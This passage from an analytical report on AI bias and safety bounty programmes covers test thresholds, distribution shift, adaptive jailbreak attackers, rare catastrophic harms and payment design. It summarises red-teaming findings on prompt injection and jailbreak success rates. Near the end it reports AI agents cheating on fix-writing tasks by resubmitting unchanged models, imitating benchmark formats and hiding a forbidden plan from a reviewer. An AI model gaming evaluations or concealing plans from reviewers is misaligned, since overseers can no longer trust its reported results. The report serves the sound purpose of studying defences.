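The failures themselves may also disappear or change. Canesse and colleagues listed the 50 clearest failures of each of eight models. The lists covered 309 different prompts, 241 of which appeared on only one list. The true overlap is probably larger because each list stops at 50.

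A careful owner would therefore treat the new model as f₀ with an empty list and run every old submission against it as a new entry, retraining the fixes that depend on the weights. The group functions remain useful even if the fixes no longer work, because they identify where earlier models went wrong. If the old model is still running, it can also serve as the fix for any group on which it remains better, just as an earlier version does in a repair.

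The check needs fresh hidden examples, because some old fixes passed the old ones partly by luck and would do so again. It needs far fewer than the original bounty did if the program tests each old pair against the unpatched new model, because the list of tests is then complete before anyone sees a result. For 200 pairs at ε = 0.01, the bound for lists written in advance requires about 2.9 million examples instead of 840 million. At a more realistic precision, the check can be very cheap. Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per benchmark trying their prompts on another model.

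The owner may not know that a recheck is due, because companies that host models sometimes serve a new version under the old name, as Marchenko and Somov warn about their own results. If a bounty routes a group to someone else's model, the owner should rerun the tests on a schedule rather than wait for an announcement.

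## When a verified fix does not make the deployed model safer

A fix that passes the hidden test improves the model on inputs like those in the test. The deployed model may face different inputs, either because the owner collected unsuitable data or because people change what they ask, sometimes to get around the fix.

### What the test data leave out

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a bounty can't make up for unrepresentative samples or missing facts about the inputs. The survey *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) treats this dependence on existing data as the framework's main weakness.

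Suppose questions in Amharic make up 2 per cent of a chatbot's real traffic but only 0.1 per cent of its hidden test set, and a fix lowers the rate of bad answers to them from 50 to 10 per cent. The true gain is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.0075 at ε = 0.01. The gain measured on the test set is about 0.0004, so the program rejects the fix.

Facts missing from the prompt are harder to make up for. A network engineer checking her own company's defences and a thief planning a break-in may send a chatbot the same words. No group function that takes only the prompt as input can distinguish them, and any response will be wrong for one of the two. Proof of the user's job might distinguish them, but a submitter can't supply it.

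Globus-Harris and colleagues reply that persistent error on a group shows where to collect better data. This reply works fairly well when facts are missing, although the owner still can't tell whether a new fact would help or the cases are inherently unpredictable. It doesn't work for people the owner never sampled, because if the model fails a group only outside the test data, the group's measured error is never high.

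Participants might notice such a group themselves and submit new examples of it. But the program would have no hidden data from the same source, so it couldn't distinguish a real pattern from a cherry-picked list. Globus-Harris and colleagues leave this problem open. The problem may be easier to solve for a chatbot than for a census model, because the owner can pull fresh prompts of the reported kind from current traffic and have both models answer them.

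### When the mixture of inputs changes

Even if the test data were representative at first, the population can change later. Repairs give some protection against this. Let g₁, …, g_k be the named groups, and suppose a share w_j of the new population comes from group g_j, selected within the group in the same way as before. The error on the new population is then the weighted average of the errors on the groups. With high probability, the current model f_t has an error on each group at most ε/μ_j above that of any earlier version f_ℓ, so

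$$L_{\text{new}}(f_t)=\sum_j w_j\,L(f_t,g_j)\le L_{\text{new}}(f_\ell)+\epsilon\sum_j \frac{w_j}{\mu_j}.$$

If error has not risen on any named group, it has not risen on any mixture of those groups, up to the last term. The owner doesn't need to know the groups' new shares in advance. The owner can cover inputs outside every named group by making them a group of their own.

In the earlier example, groups A and B had weights of 0.30 and 0.25. Two fixes and a repair lowered the error from 0.300 to 0.200 on A and from 0.280 to 0.120 on B. If a new population is half A and half B, its error falls from 0.29 to 0.16. With ε = 0.01, the last term is 0.037, so the guarantee is still informative.

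The guarantee is often too weak to be useful for small groups. If the groups don't overlap, w_j/μ_j is the factor by which a group's share has grown. If a group grows a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent of all inputs, its term is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the guarantee no longer limits the error. A safety team would worry about just this kind of sudden surge in a rare type of request.

An improvement can also be reversed if the mix of inputs within a group changes. Suppose 80 per cent of the questions about children's doses concern common medicines and 20 per cent concern rare ones. A fix lowers the rate of dangerous answers from 30 to 5 per cent on common medicines but raises it from 20 to 60 per cent on rare ones. The group's overall error rate falls from 28 to 16 per cent, and the program accepts the fix if the group is large enough. If an outbreak of an unusual disease then raises the share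 of questions about rare medicines to half, the patched model's error rate is 32.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the old model.

Language models can be very sensitive to differences of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a query, even with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Two test sets on the same topic could therefore give very different error rates. The inequality gives no limit for inputs unlike any in the test data.

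### Attackers who switch methods

Attackers choose inputs that work. Suppose one family of similar attacks, A, gets a harmful answer 60 per cent of the time until a fix lowers this to 5 per cent. Another family, B, has always worked 50 per cent of the time.

| | Success of A | Success of B | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix, everyone uses A | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| After the fix, everyone still uses A | 5% | 50% | 5% |
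| After the fix, half switch to B | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| After the fix, everyone switches to B | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The test measures a gain of 55 points on family A, but once all attackers have switched to family B, attacks succeed only 10 points less often than before the fix. This is consistent with the mixture argument, because the patched model is no worse than the old one against family B. However, that argument applies to two models facing the same attacks, while the owner cares about how often attacks succeed before and after the fix.

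If attackers can switch easily between attack families, a fix for the most successful family, A, lowers their success rate only to that of the next one, B. A submitter who foresaw the switch could offer a fix for B in advance. But if the test set contains only recorded attacks and they all used A, the measured gain is zero and the program rejects the fix. To detect the gain, the owner would have to include attacks that nobody has yet used against the deployed model.

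Researchers have found that few defences withstand attackers who can adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, which let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result is encouraging but narrow. The attacker was trying to extract secrets that the testers had planted, so the code could search each reply for them, but advice on making a weapon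 contains no fixed phrase to search for.

The number of attempts also matters. In developers' own tests, the success rate of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, fell slowly. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025) to the International AI Safety Report reports that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, so a single-attempt test would make the same defence look strong. Some newer models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, do much better in their developers' tests.

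### Making attacks more expensive

A patch can still be useful even if every model remains breakable, because attackers have to work harder. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's testers found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. Getting answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method on one model, but more than seven hours and a new attack on another model released six months later.

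A success rate alone would not show this improvement, since both attacks eventually worked about equally well. In the example of A and B, fixing A would be worth far more if A took a minute to carry out and B took a day. The owner could measure this by giving testers a fixed number of hours against each version of the model and recording how many succeed. Doing this for thousands of submissions would cost too much, but the owner could occasionally test the whole patched model this way.

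The UK AI Security Institute also found that progress was uneven, with jailbreaks often much easier to find outside biological misuse, even on the same model. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can give governments and others time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

Attackers can also switch to another company's model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The tests used known techniques, so an attacker who adapts might still break the first two. Another patch to a model that already resists these techniques does little to stop someone who can get equally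 useful help from a less secure model for less than $300. The patch does more if the patched model is the more capable of the two.

### Harms too rare for the threshold

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a group on which the model gives a harmful answer half the time, and a fix lowers this to 5 per cent. On a service that handles a billion prompts a day, harmful answers from this group would fall from 5,000 to 500 a day. Yet the gain is only

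$$\mu\Delta = 0.00001 \times 0.45 = 0.0000045.$$

At ε = 0.01, the acceptance threshold is about 1,700 times as large. To be sure of accepting the fix, the owner would have to lower ε to 0.0000045 and measure the gain to within a quarter of that. For a single submission and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the general bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{32\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}=\frac{32\times 3.69}{(0.0000045)^2}\approx 5.8\text{ trillion}$$

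hidden prompts, and repeated submissions would raise the number much further.

Bernstein's inequality requires far fewer, because prompts outside the group add nothing to the measured gain. The variance σ² of one prompt's contribution is therefore at most μ, or 0.00001. With t for the permitted measurement error, ε/4, the inequality requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,\bigl(2\sigma^2+\tfrac{2}{3}t\bigr)}{t^2}\approx 60\text{ million}.$$

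That is about 100,000 times fewer, but still far more than anyone would pay people to score. Only about 600 of the 60 million prompts would belong to the group. The rest only help estimate how rare the group is, which the owner can do by running g on unlabelled traffic. The owner therefore needs to pay people to judge only the replies to those 600 prompts.

The table shows how much the requirement depends on where the prompts come from. Each row is for one submission and allows an error of a quarter of the gain, with 95 per cent confidence.

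| Source of the test prompts | Group's share of them | Gain on them | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, general bound | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000045 | 5.8 trillion |
| All traffic, low-variance bound | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000045 | 60 million |
| Dangerous requests only, low-variance bound | 1 in 10 | 0.045 | 6,000 |
| The group only, general bound | All | 0.45 | 580 |

### Severity weights

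The owner could count some harms more heavily than others, but the program would still need just as many prompts. If a harmful answer in this group counts as 1,700 ordinary bad answers, the gain rises to about 0.0077 and passes the threshold. But rescaling the losses back to a range of 0 to 1 makes the gain as small as before.

A smaller test set would give erratic results. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none from the group, and the measured gain would then be zero. If the sample contains one and the fix corrects the answer, that prompt alone adds 0.17 to the measured gain, more than 20 times the threshold. Weights still help in deciding which fixes are worth having, but they don't make a rare harm easier to measure.

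People also disagree about the weights. In *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), participants discussing bounties for harms to queer people said that judgements of severity depend on who makes them, and one suggested a framework for creating severity frameworks instead of a single scale. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI developers listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are.

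The industry is trying to agree on how to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft framework when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The proposal resembles CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Such ratings help a company decide what to repair first, but the gain formula also requires a measure of how much worse one jailbreak is than another, such as whether a critical one is ten times or ten thousand times as bad as a minor one.

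### A separate test for dangerous requests

A test set made only of dangerous requests makes rare harms common enough to measure. If the group makes up a tenth of that set, the gain is 0.045, which is six times the usual threshold, and 6,000 prompts are enough to measure it. Each accepted fix lowers the average loss on this set by a minimum amount, so the limit on the number of updates still applies.

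Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already uses separate private tests for chemical and biological misuse, and gives the chance that an attack succeeds on one attempt. On the chemical test in November 2026, this chance was 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at 1.4 per cent, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

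The fall in harm in actual use depends on how common dangerous requests are, as well as on the gain on such a test. If they make up one in 10,000 real prompts, a gain of 0.045 on the test corresponds to 0.0000045 across all prompts. The owner can estimate the test gain well but may have only a rough idea of how common the requests are. The owner also chooses the test's mixture of attacks, so a submission may be accepted because it addresses a family of attacks that the test happens to overrepresent.

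Testing only dangerous requests also can't show whether the fixed model refuses harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers both kinds of request, combining four public evaluations with its own test of whether refusals survive common attack techniques. A single index is convenient for comparing models, but a bounty owner should keep the two results separate, because in a combined score, answering more harmless questions could offset providing one more route to a weapon.

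### Sampling within the group

The test that needs the fewest prompts uses only those that g picks out. With 100 of them, the owner would expect about 50 harmful answers from the current model and 5 from the fixed one. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The prompts should come from fresh traffic, because a submitter who wrote them could choose ones that favor the fix.

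Dropping the weight from the test also removes the limit on the list's length. If the program accepted any fix that lowered a group's error by 0.20, submitters could report 100,000 separate groups of this size. The owner would need some other limit, such as a minimum number of harmful answers prevented per day. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention a version of their guarantee that uses the same tolerance for every group, but it covers only groups above a minimum weight, so it would leave out the rarest ones.

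Sometimes the prompt is common but the harmful reply is rare. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Olmo-3-7B's most likely reply was harmful for 0.3 per cent of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 17.9 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent. Judge error may explain part of these increases, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of the requests.

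They also found a way to estimate such rates with fewer samples, called *importance sampling*. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful replies often, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. A reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95 per cent of the time. A bounty program would need these estimates for both the current model and the fix. That requires access to the internals of both, which a submitter who routes the group to another company's model can't provide.

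### When one failure is too many

Better measurement doesn't help if the average is the wrong thing to measure. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Someone who wants instructions for such an attack may need only one good answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

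$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Lowering an attack's success rate from 50 to 5 per cent per attempt is a large gain on average, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 99.4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 1 per cent, the success rate per attempt has to be about one in a million. Testers would need about three million attempts without a successful attack to establish that with 95 per cent confidence, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

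Average loss can also fall while the chance of a catastrophic answer rises. Suppose a minor error has a loss of 0.01 and a catastrophic answer has a loss of 1. A fix that lowers the rate of minor errors from 30 to 5 per cent but adds one catastrophic answer per 1,000 prompts lowers the average loss by 0.0015. The program would accept this fix if its threshold were low enough.

To prevent this trade, the owner could set a maximum rate for each severe harm and reject any fix that might push the patched model above it, however large the average gain. If the fix changes the model's weights, the owner would have to test the whole model. If the current model already exceeds a limit, the program should still merge fixes that lower the rate, but the owner shouldn't deploy the model until it meets the limit.

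Such a limit still applies to an average, though over a narrower set of prompts. A worst-case limit would require the probability of harm to stay below some level on every permitted input. An update can be necessary to meet that limit without lowering the worst case, so the gain formula no longer limits the number of updates. In the example of A and B, fixing B alone leaves the worst case at 60 per cent, although the owner will eventually need that fix.

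Random tests can't confirm a worst-case limit, since the one bad input may never come up. A search by attackers can refute such a limit with a single example, but a failed search shows only that those attackers found nothing in the time they had. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate failure rates too low for random sampling to detect. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked best on the small models they tested, but they concluded that stronger worst-case guarantees would need new methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work to sampling in a trained model's activations, and notes that a related method with mathematical guarantees covers only random networks simple enough to analyse.

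Developers combine several safeguards. Three layers that each stopped 90 per cent of attacks would let through only one attack in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but they are unlikely to be, because attackers look for inputs that pass all the layers at once. Restricting what the system can do gives firmer protection. An agent that can't send email can't leak a document by email, whatever an attacker writes, but it also can't send the messages its user wants.

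## Paying submitters and handling reports without a fix

In the 2023 student competition, teams earned points in proportion to the gain of each update that the shared model accepted. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose the same rule for money. If r is the payment per unit of error, the payments for a whole series of updates add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\,[L(f_{t-1})-L(f_t)] = r\,[L(f_0)-L(f_T)] \le r\,L(f_0).$$

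In the total payout, each intermediate model's error is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last errors remain. The owner therefore knows the largest possible bill before the bounty opens. At $100,000 per unit of error, the owner of the original model in the 2022 class table, which had an error of 0.2796, would pay at most $27,960. The team that lowered the error to 0.1668 would have earned $11,280.

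Measured gains cancel in the same way, so the limit holds for payments based on the hidden test set. It holds even if some gains are due to chance, although the owner then pays for improvements that don't exist.

A submitter can't earn more by splitting a fix into parts. If m is an intermediate version of the model, the two payments are r[L(f) − L(m)] and r[L(m) − L(f′)], which add up to the payment for going from f to f′ at once. Splitting can even forfeit the payment, because each part must meet the acceptance threshold. At ε = 0.01, a fix with a gain of 0.02 earns $2,000 whole or as two halves, but three equal parts would each have a gain of 0.0067, below the threshold of 0.0075, and earn nothing. A submitter also can't damage the model and then get paid to repair it, because the program rejects changes that raise the measured error.

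### Timing, copying and flooding

The gain from a fix can depend on the order in which fixes arrive. In the earlier example of overlapping groups, the fix for B had a gain of 0.03 if it arrived first, but only 0.02 if it arrived after the fix for A, because it then undid part of A's improvement. The automatic repair recovered the other 0.01. If the owner credits that gain to the person whose fix triggered the repair, B's submitter earns $3,000 in either order.

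When two people find the same errors, the first one takes the whole payment. After the 2023 competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggested raising the reward over time, or with the number of earlier updates, so that people would keep working as improvements became harder to find.

Raising the rate, whether with each accepted update or over time, weakens the original rule. Suppose each accepted update raises the rate by a tenth of its starting value. A fix with a gain of 0.04 earns $4,000 as one submission, but $1,000 + $1,100 + $1,200 + $1,300 = $4,600 when split into four equal submissions. If the rate rises with time instead, a submitter has a reason to delay submitting a fix while the model keeps failing people. I would rather train a good starting model, so that the first submitters can't collect most of the money for easy gains.

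Copying an accepted fix earns nothing because the model already contains it, and someone who improves on it is paid only for the extra gain. Copying a fix still waiting for its test is more worrying. Teams in 2023 posted links to their models in a shared GitHub repository, where a rival might have found them. Private submission with a recorded arrival time would prevent such copying.

Paying for submissions makes flooding more tempting. In the earlier coin-flip example, about a quarter of worthless fixes passed the threshold. Each pass would pay at least $750, so a worthless submission would earn nearly $190 on average until payments reached the total limit. One team flooded the 2023 competition even though no money was at stake. A daily limit slows flooding, but worthless submissions are still profitable.

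### Betting on a shared model

In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) proposed a payment rule that makes worthless submissions unprofitable. They were responding to the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve the company's film-rating predictions by 10 per cent. A 9.9 per cent improvement earned nothing, a 20 per cent improvement earned no more than a 10 per cent one, and competitors had good reason to keep their methods secret.

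In their scheme, the organiser publishes a current model, and anyone may replace it by placing a bet. When betting closes, the organiser reveals the test data. Each participant's profit is the test loss of the model they replaced minus the test loss of their replacement, so anyone who made the predictions worse loses money.

When the profits are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as in the bounty, so the organiser pays only for the difference in loss between the first and last models. The idea comes from prediction markets, where *market scoring rules* let traders take turns changing a published probability. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes that almost all the payment terms cancel there too. Abernethy and Frongillo add that an organiser with a fixed budget can rescale the loss so that the most it could have to pay equals the budget.

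If the owner of a bounty paid for accepted fixes according to their gain on 1,000 fresh records but never charged for losses, submitters could profit from worthless fixes. In the coin-flip example, a submitter would earn about $400 on average from an accepted worthless fix, because they would be paid by luck half the time and owe nothing the other half. Charging for losses too would reduce that average to zero.

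The drawback is that participants must deposit enough to cover their losses. A fix for a tenth of all inputs could in the worst case raise the error by 0.10, so the deposit would be $10,000. Abernethy and Frongillo expect this to deter people and suggest handing out vouchers. Their scheme also publishes every change immediately and relies on later participants to undo bad ones for profit. That is fine for film ratings, but a chatbot's owner can't leave a harmful change in place until somebody bets against it. The sensible combination is to test each change before merging it, as the bounty does, and delay payment until the owner has measured the gain on fresh data.

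### What small groups are worth

Paying for the gain means paying very little for updates that help small groups. In the 2022 table, the last update lowered its group's error by 0.24, about twice as much as the first update's 0.1133. But the last group had a weight of 0.0009, compared with 0.5238 for the first group, men. At $100,000 per unit of gain, the first update would earn about $5,900, roughly 275 times the $22 or so for the last.

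The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI, objected to the scoring in Twitter's 2021 contest, where a harm scored higher if it affected more users. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, the League argued that such scoring discourages people from looking for biases against smaller groups, such as trans people. Some of the *Bound by the Bounty* researchers had entered the contest and were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people.

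The obvious correction is to make the payment depend less on weight. The table shows two such rules applied to the same updates. The last column shows the result if a submitter splits a group into four equal parts, the fix helps each part equally, and all four pass the threshold.

| Payment in proportion to | First update | Last update | First divided by last | Effect of splitting a group into four |
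|---|---|---|---|---|
| μΔ | 0.0593 | 0.0002 | 275 | None |
| √μ × Δ | 0.0820 | 0.0072 | 11 | Doubles the payment |
| Δ alone | 0.1133 | 0.2400 | 0.47 | Quadruples the payment |

Both alternatives reward people for slicing a large group into small ones, which helps nobody.

Changing the loss works better. The owner can make a mistake about a member of some small group count ten times as much. If the group makes up 1 per cent of inputs, it then accounts for about 9 per cent of the weighted average, and paying for the fall in that average still limits the bill and protects against splitting. But the owner has to name the favoured groups beforehand, so the finder of a group that nobody thought of still earns $22. A separate fund for reports about small groups, with people deciding the awards, could cover some of these cases.

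The workshop behind *Bound by the Bounty* raised an obstacle besides money, which is that taking part could expose someone's sexuality against their will. The paper argues that bounties can't work unless the affected communities own them, a much bigger change than adjusting a formula.

### What past programmes asked for

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* found five programmes from 2021 to 2024. None required a fix for an existing model. The table covers the four with published prizes.

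| Programme | What participants submitted | Prizes | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | A written account of a harm, with code to reproduce it | $7,000 for five winners | No further public bounty |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | A new model that labels faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 offered | No results that the survey could find |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | Biased replies from a chatbot | $24,000 offered | A winner, and a promised second contest that the survey could not trace |
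| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Prompts, data, classifiers or essays, depending on the contest | About $10,000 per contest | Published lists of winners |

Twitter gave contest entrants one week. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the work, told Tech Brew (2021) that the hardest part was building a scoring system for harms, because earlier research rarely divided them into items with assigned values. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes failures well beyond the racial bias that users had noticed. Twitter had largely abandoned the cropping tool before the contest, so there was little need to repair it. The Algorithmic Justice League criticised the company for not publishing the winners' scores and for giving nothing to the people who first raised the problem.

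The Defense Department's contest required no programming. Participants chatted with an open-source language model and looked for discrimination relevant to the department. The winner, a security professional named Keith Hoodlet, found that the model was biased against pregnant women and tended to answer superior officers with "yes, sir!". He received $9,000, and everyone who passed the qualifying stage was due $250. The survey does not mention any fix to the model.

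One of Humane Intelligence's contests came closest to asking for half of a certificate, the group function g. At the advanced level, entrants built a program that estimates how likely a prompt is to produce a bad output, and the organisers scored it on holdout data. Adding a cut-off would turn this program into g. Beginners wrote prompts that produced harmful outputs, and intermediate entrants generated data to fill gaps in a dataset. The contest reused reports from an earlier public red-teaming exercise run by the same organisation, though most such reports were not reused.

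### Bounties in late 2026

Bounty money has since moved to security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes higher rewards for flaws in OpenAI's systems. An exceptional critical finding can now earn about 25 times what Twitter paid all its winners in total. A critic at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch explained the difference in 2021 by saying that security flaws threaten a company's finances and bring in regulators, while the people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not the company's customers.

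OpenAI's bounty pays for reports of flaws, and the company fixes them. In a separate exercise that OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Cathedral's chief executive says the work will include testing fixes, so these outsiders may also help with repairs, but as hired partners.

Contests to make models misbehave also reward attacks without requiring a fix. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). It leaves any defence to the developers. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme likewise search for attacks on its safety filters, and Anthropic's researchers then redesign the filters.

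Nobody asks a jailbreaker for a fix, which makes sense because the attacker usually sees only a chat window, can't train the model, and may not know why the attack works. Demanding a fix would lose the report. But a valid report then joins a queue, and Kenway, François and colleagues warn in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* that organisations need "digestive systems" to rank, assess and act on what they receive.

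Software security shows how long that queue can get. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to software maintainers. Only about 4 per cent therefore had a recorded fix, even though a software flaw is usually easier to identify precisely than an unwanted behaviour in a language model.

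### Who supplies the missing fix

When a report comes without a fix, the developer is the natural first choice to find one, and for a chatbot much of that work can be automatic. A failing group of census records may have no fix because nobody can predict those people's incomes. But a chatbot's developer always has a few standard fixes to try on a reported group, such as a refusal, a stronger model or a stricter instruction. If one of them passes the test, the report becomes a full certificate without further work by the reporter.

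Suppose a reporter describes questions about children's medicine doses, and the owner collects 100 fresh ones, all legitimate. The current model gives 30 dangerous answers and a stronger model gives 12. Refusing every question avoids dangerous answers but produces 100 wrongful refusals. If one dangerous answer counts as much as 5 wrongful refusals, the losses are 150, 60 and 100, so the program should use the stronger model. If one counts as much as 20, the losses are 600, 240 and 100, so the program should refuse until someone finds a better fix. Trying three fixes per report triples the number of checks, but the hidden test set needs to be only slightly larger.

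A second bounty could cover reports that no standard fix solves. The owner posts the confirmed group, other people compete to fix it, and the original reporter receives a share of the payment. With a gain of 0.01, the reporter might get $300 and the fixer $700. The total is still r times the gain, so the owner's spending stays limited, and nobody earns more by posing as two people. However, the reporter may wait a long time and gets nothing if the group cannot be fixed. A small fee for every confirmed report would be fairer, but it would need its own budget because the fall in error would not limit the total paid in fees.

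For a jailbreak, posting the group would also advertise the attack. Only invited fixers could take part.

### AI agents that write fixes

The third possible supplier is now realistic for some failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce one failure at a time in a small open model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and privacy violations. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read the literature and try training methods. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the agent saw the score before trying again.

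The score covered three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured how far the new model had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method was disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

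For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked when another AI questioned the model over several turns. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A bounty owner who turns a report into a test should therefore build several different tests from it.

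Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from each result and luck helped their best score, which was selected from about 150, while the researchers had one attempt. The difference in cost is harder to dispute, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the computers that trained the models.

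In a larger trial that went nearly as well, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, producing training data for all ten failures together. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

These fixes retrain the whole model, and in the main experiments, losses on the three general tests were the only side effects that could disqualify a method. An owner would therefore need to either use the retrained model only on prompts that a group function selects or test it on all prompts.

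Agents also cheat occasionally. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmarks' format in its training data or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Resubmitting was the only method that ever succeeded. Submitters to a chatbot bounty could try the same trick, because the chatbot's replies vary randomly and an identical fix may fail one test and pass the next. The program should recognise resubmissions and return the old result, and the owner should confirm a pass on fresh prompts before paying.

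The agents work by improving a score, so they can't fix a failure that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues list this as a limit of their method and propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. Reports without a fix are transcripts of this kind. People would then find failures, the tool would turn them into tests, and agents would search for fixes.

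### Sorting the reports

The route for a report depends first on whether the report itself could help someone do serious harm. If it could, it should stay out of the general queue, where too many people would see it. After that, the route depends on whether a program can check a fix and whether the score is reliable.

| Route | Which reports | What happens | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic patch | A group and a fix, a reliable score, and no serious harm if the test is wrong | The program tests the pair and merges it | In proportion to the gain |
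| Human review, with a temporary filter if the harm is serious | No fix, or a score that the owner doesn't trust | A reviewer confirms the failure on fresh prompts, then looks for a fix | A fee, plus a share of any later gain |
| Confidential handling | Working jailbreaks for weapons or cyberattacks, and anything whose details are dangerous | A small cleared team reproduces the failure and builds the fix | A fee based on severity |

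Anyone can find a few bad replies by trying often enough, so a reviewer confirming a failure should write or collect new prompts of the reported kind. About 100 prompts are enough to tell a common failure from bad luck.

A temporary filter can block the attack while the reviewer works. Peng, Michael and colleagues showed that such filters can be built quickly, from one example of each kind of attack. But a hasty filter also blocks legitimate requests, so it should expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, or forgotten filters will slowly accumulate.

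Once the filter blocks the group, the model's harmful answers there stop, so a proper fix made later may show little improvement over the filtered model. The owner should use that comparison to decide what to deploy, but should base the reward on the fix's improvement over the unfiltered model. Otherwise, submitters would be paid less for reporting failures that were urgent enough to block.

Large rewards also cause problems. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* reports warnings that high prizes attract superficial reports, that checking claims takes a lot of labour, and that a finder may demand more money by threatening to exploit a flaw. Strict entry rules would reduce the number of reports, but they would also exclude people without technical training, who may know most about the harm.

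### Secrecy and its limits

A fix can reveal a weakness even if the report stays confidential. After each accepted update in the 2023 competition, the server sent all participants the shared model's new predictions on the training data, and they could compare these with the old ones to see which people's predictions had changed. An attacker can also compare two versions of a chatbot and use the fix to find a weakness in other models that lack it.

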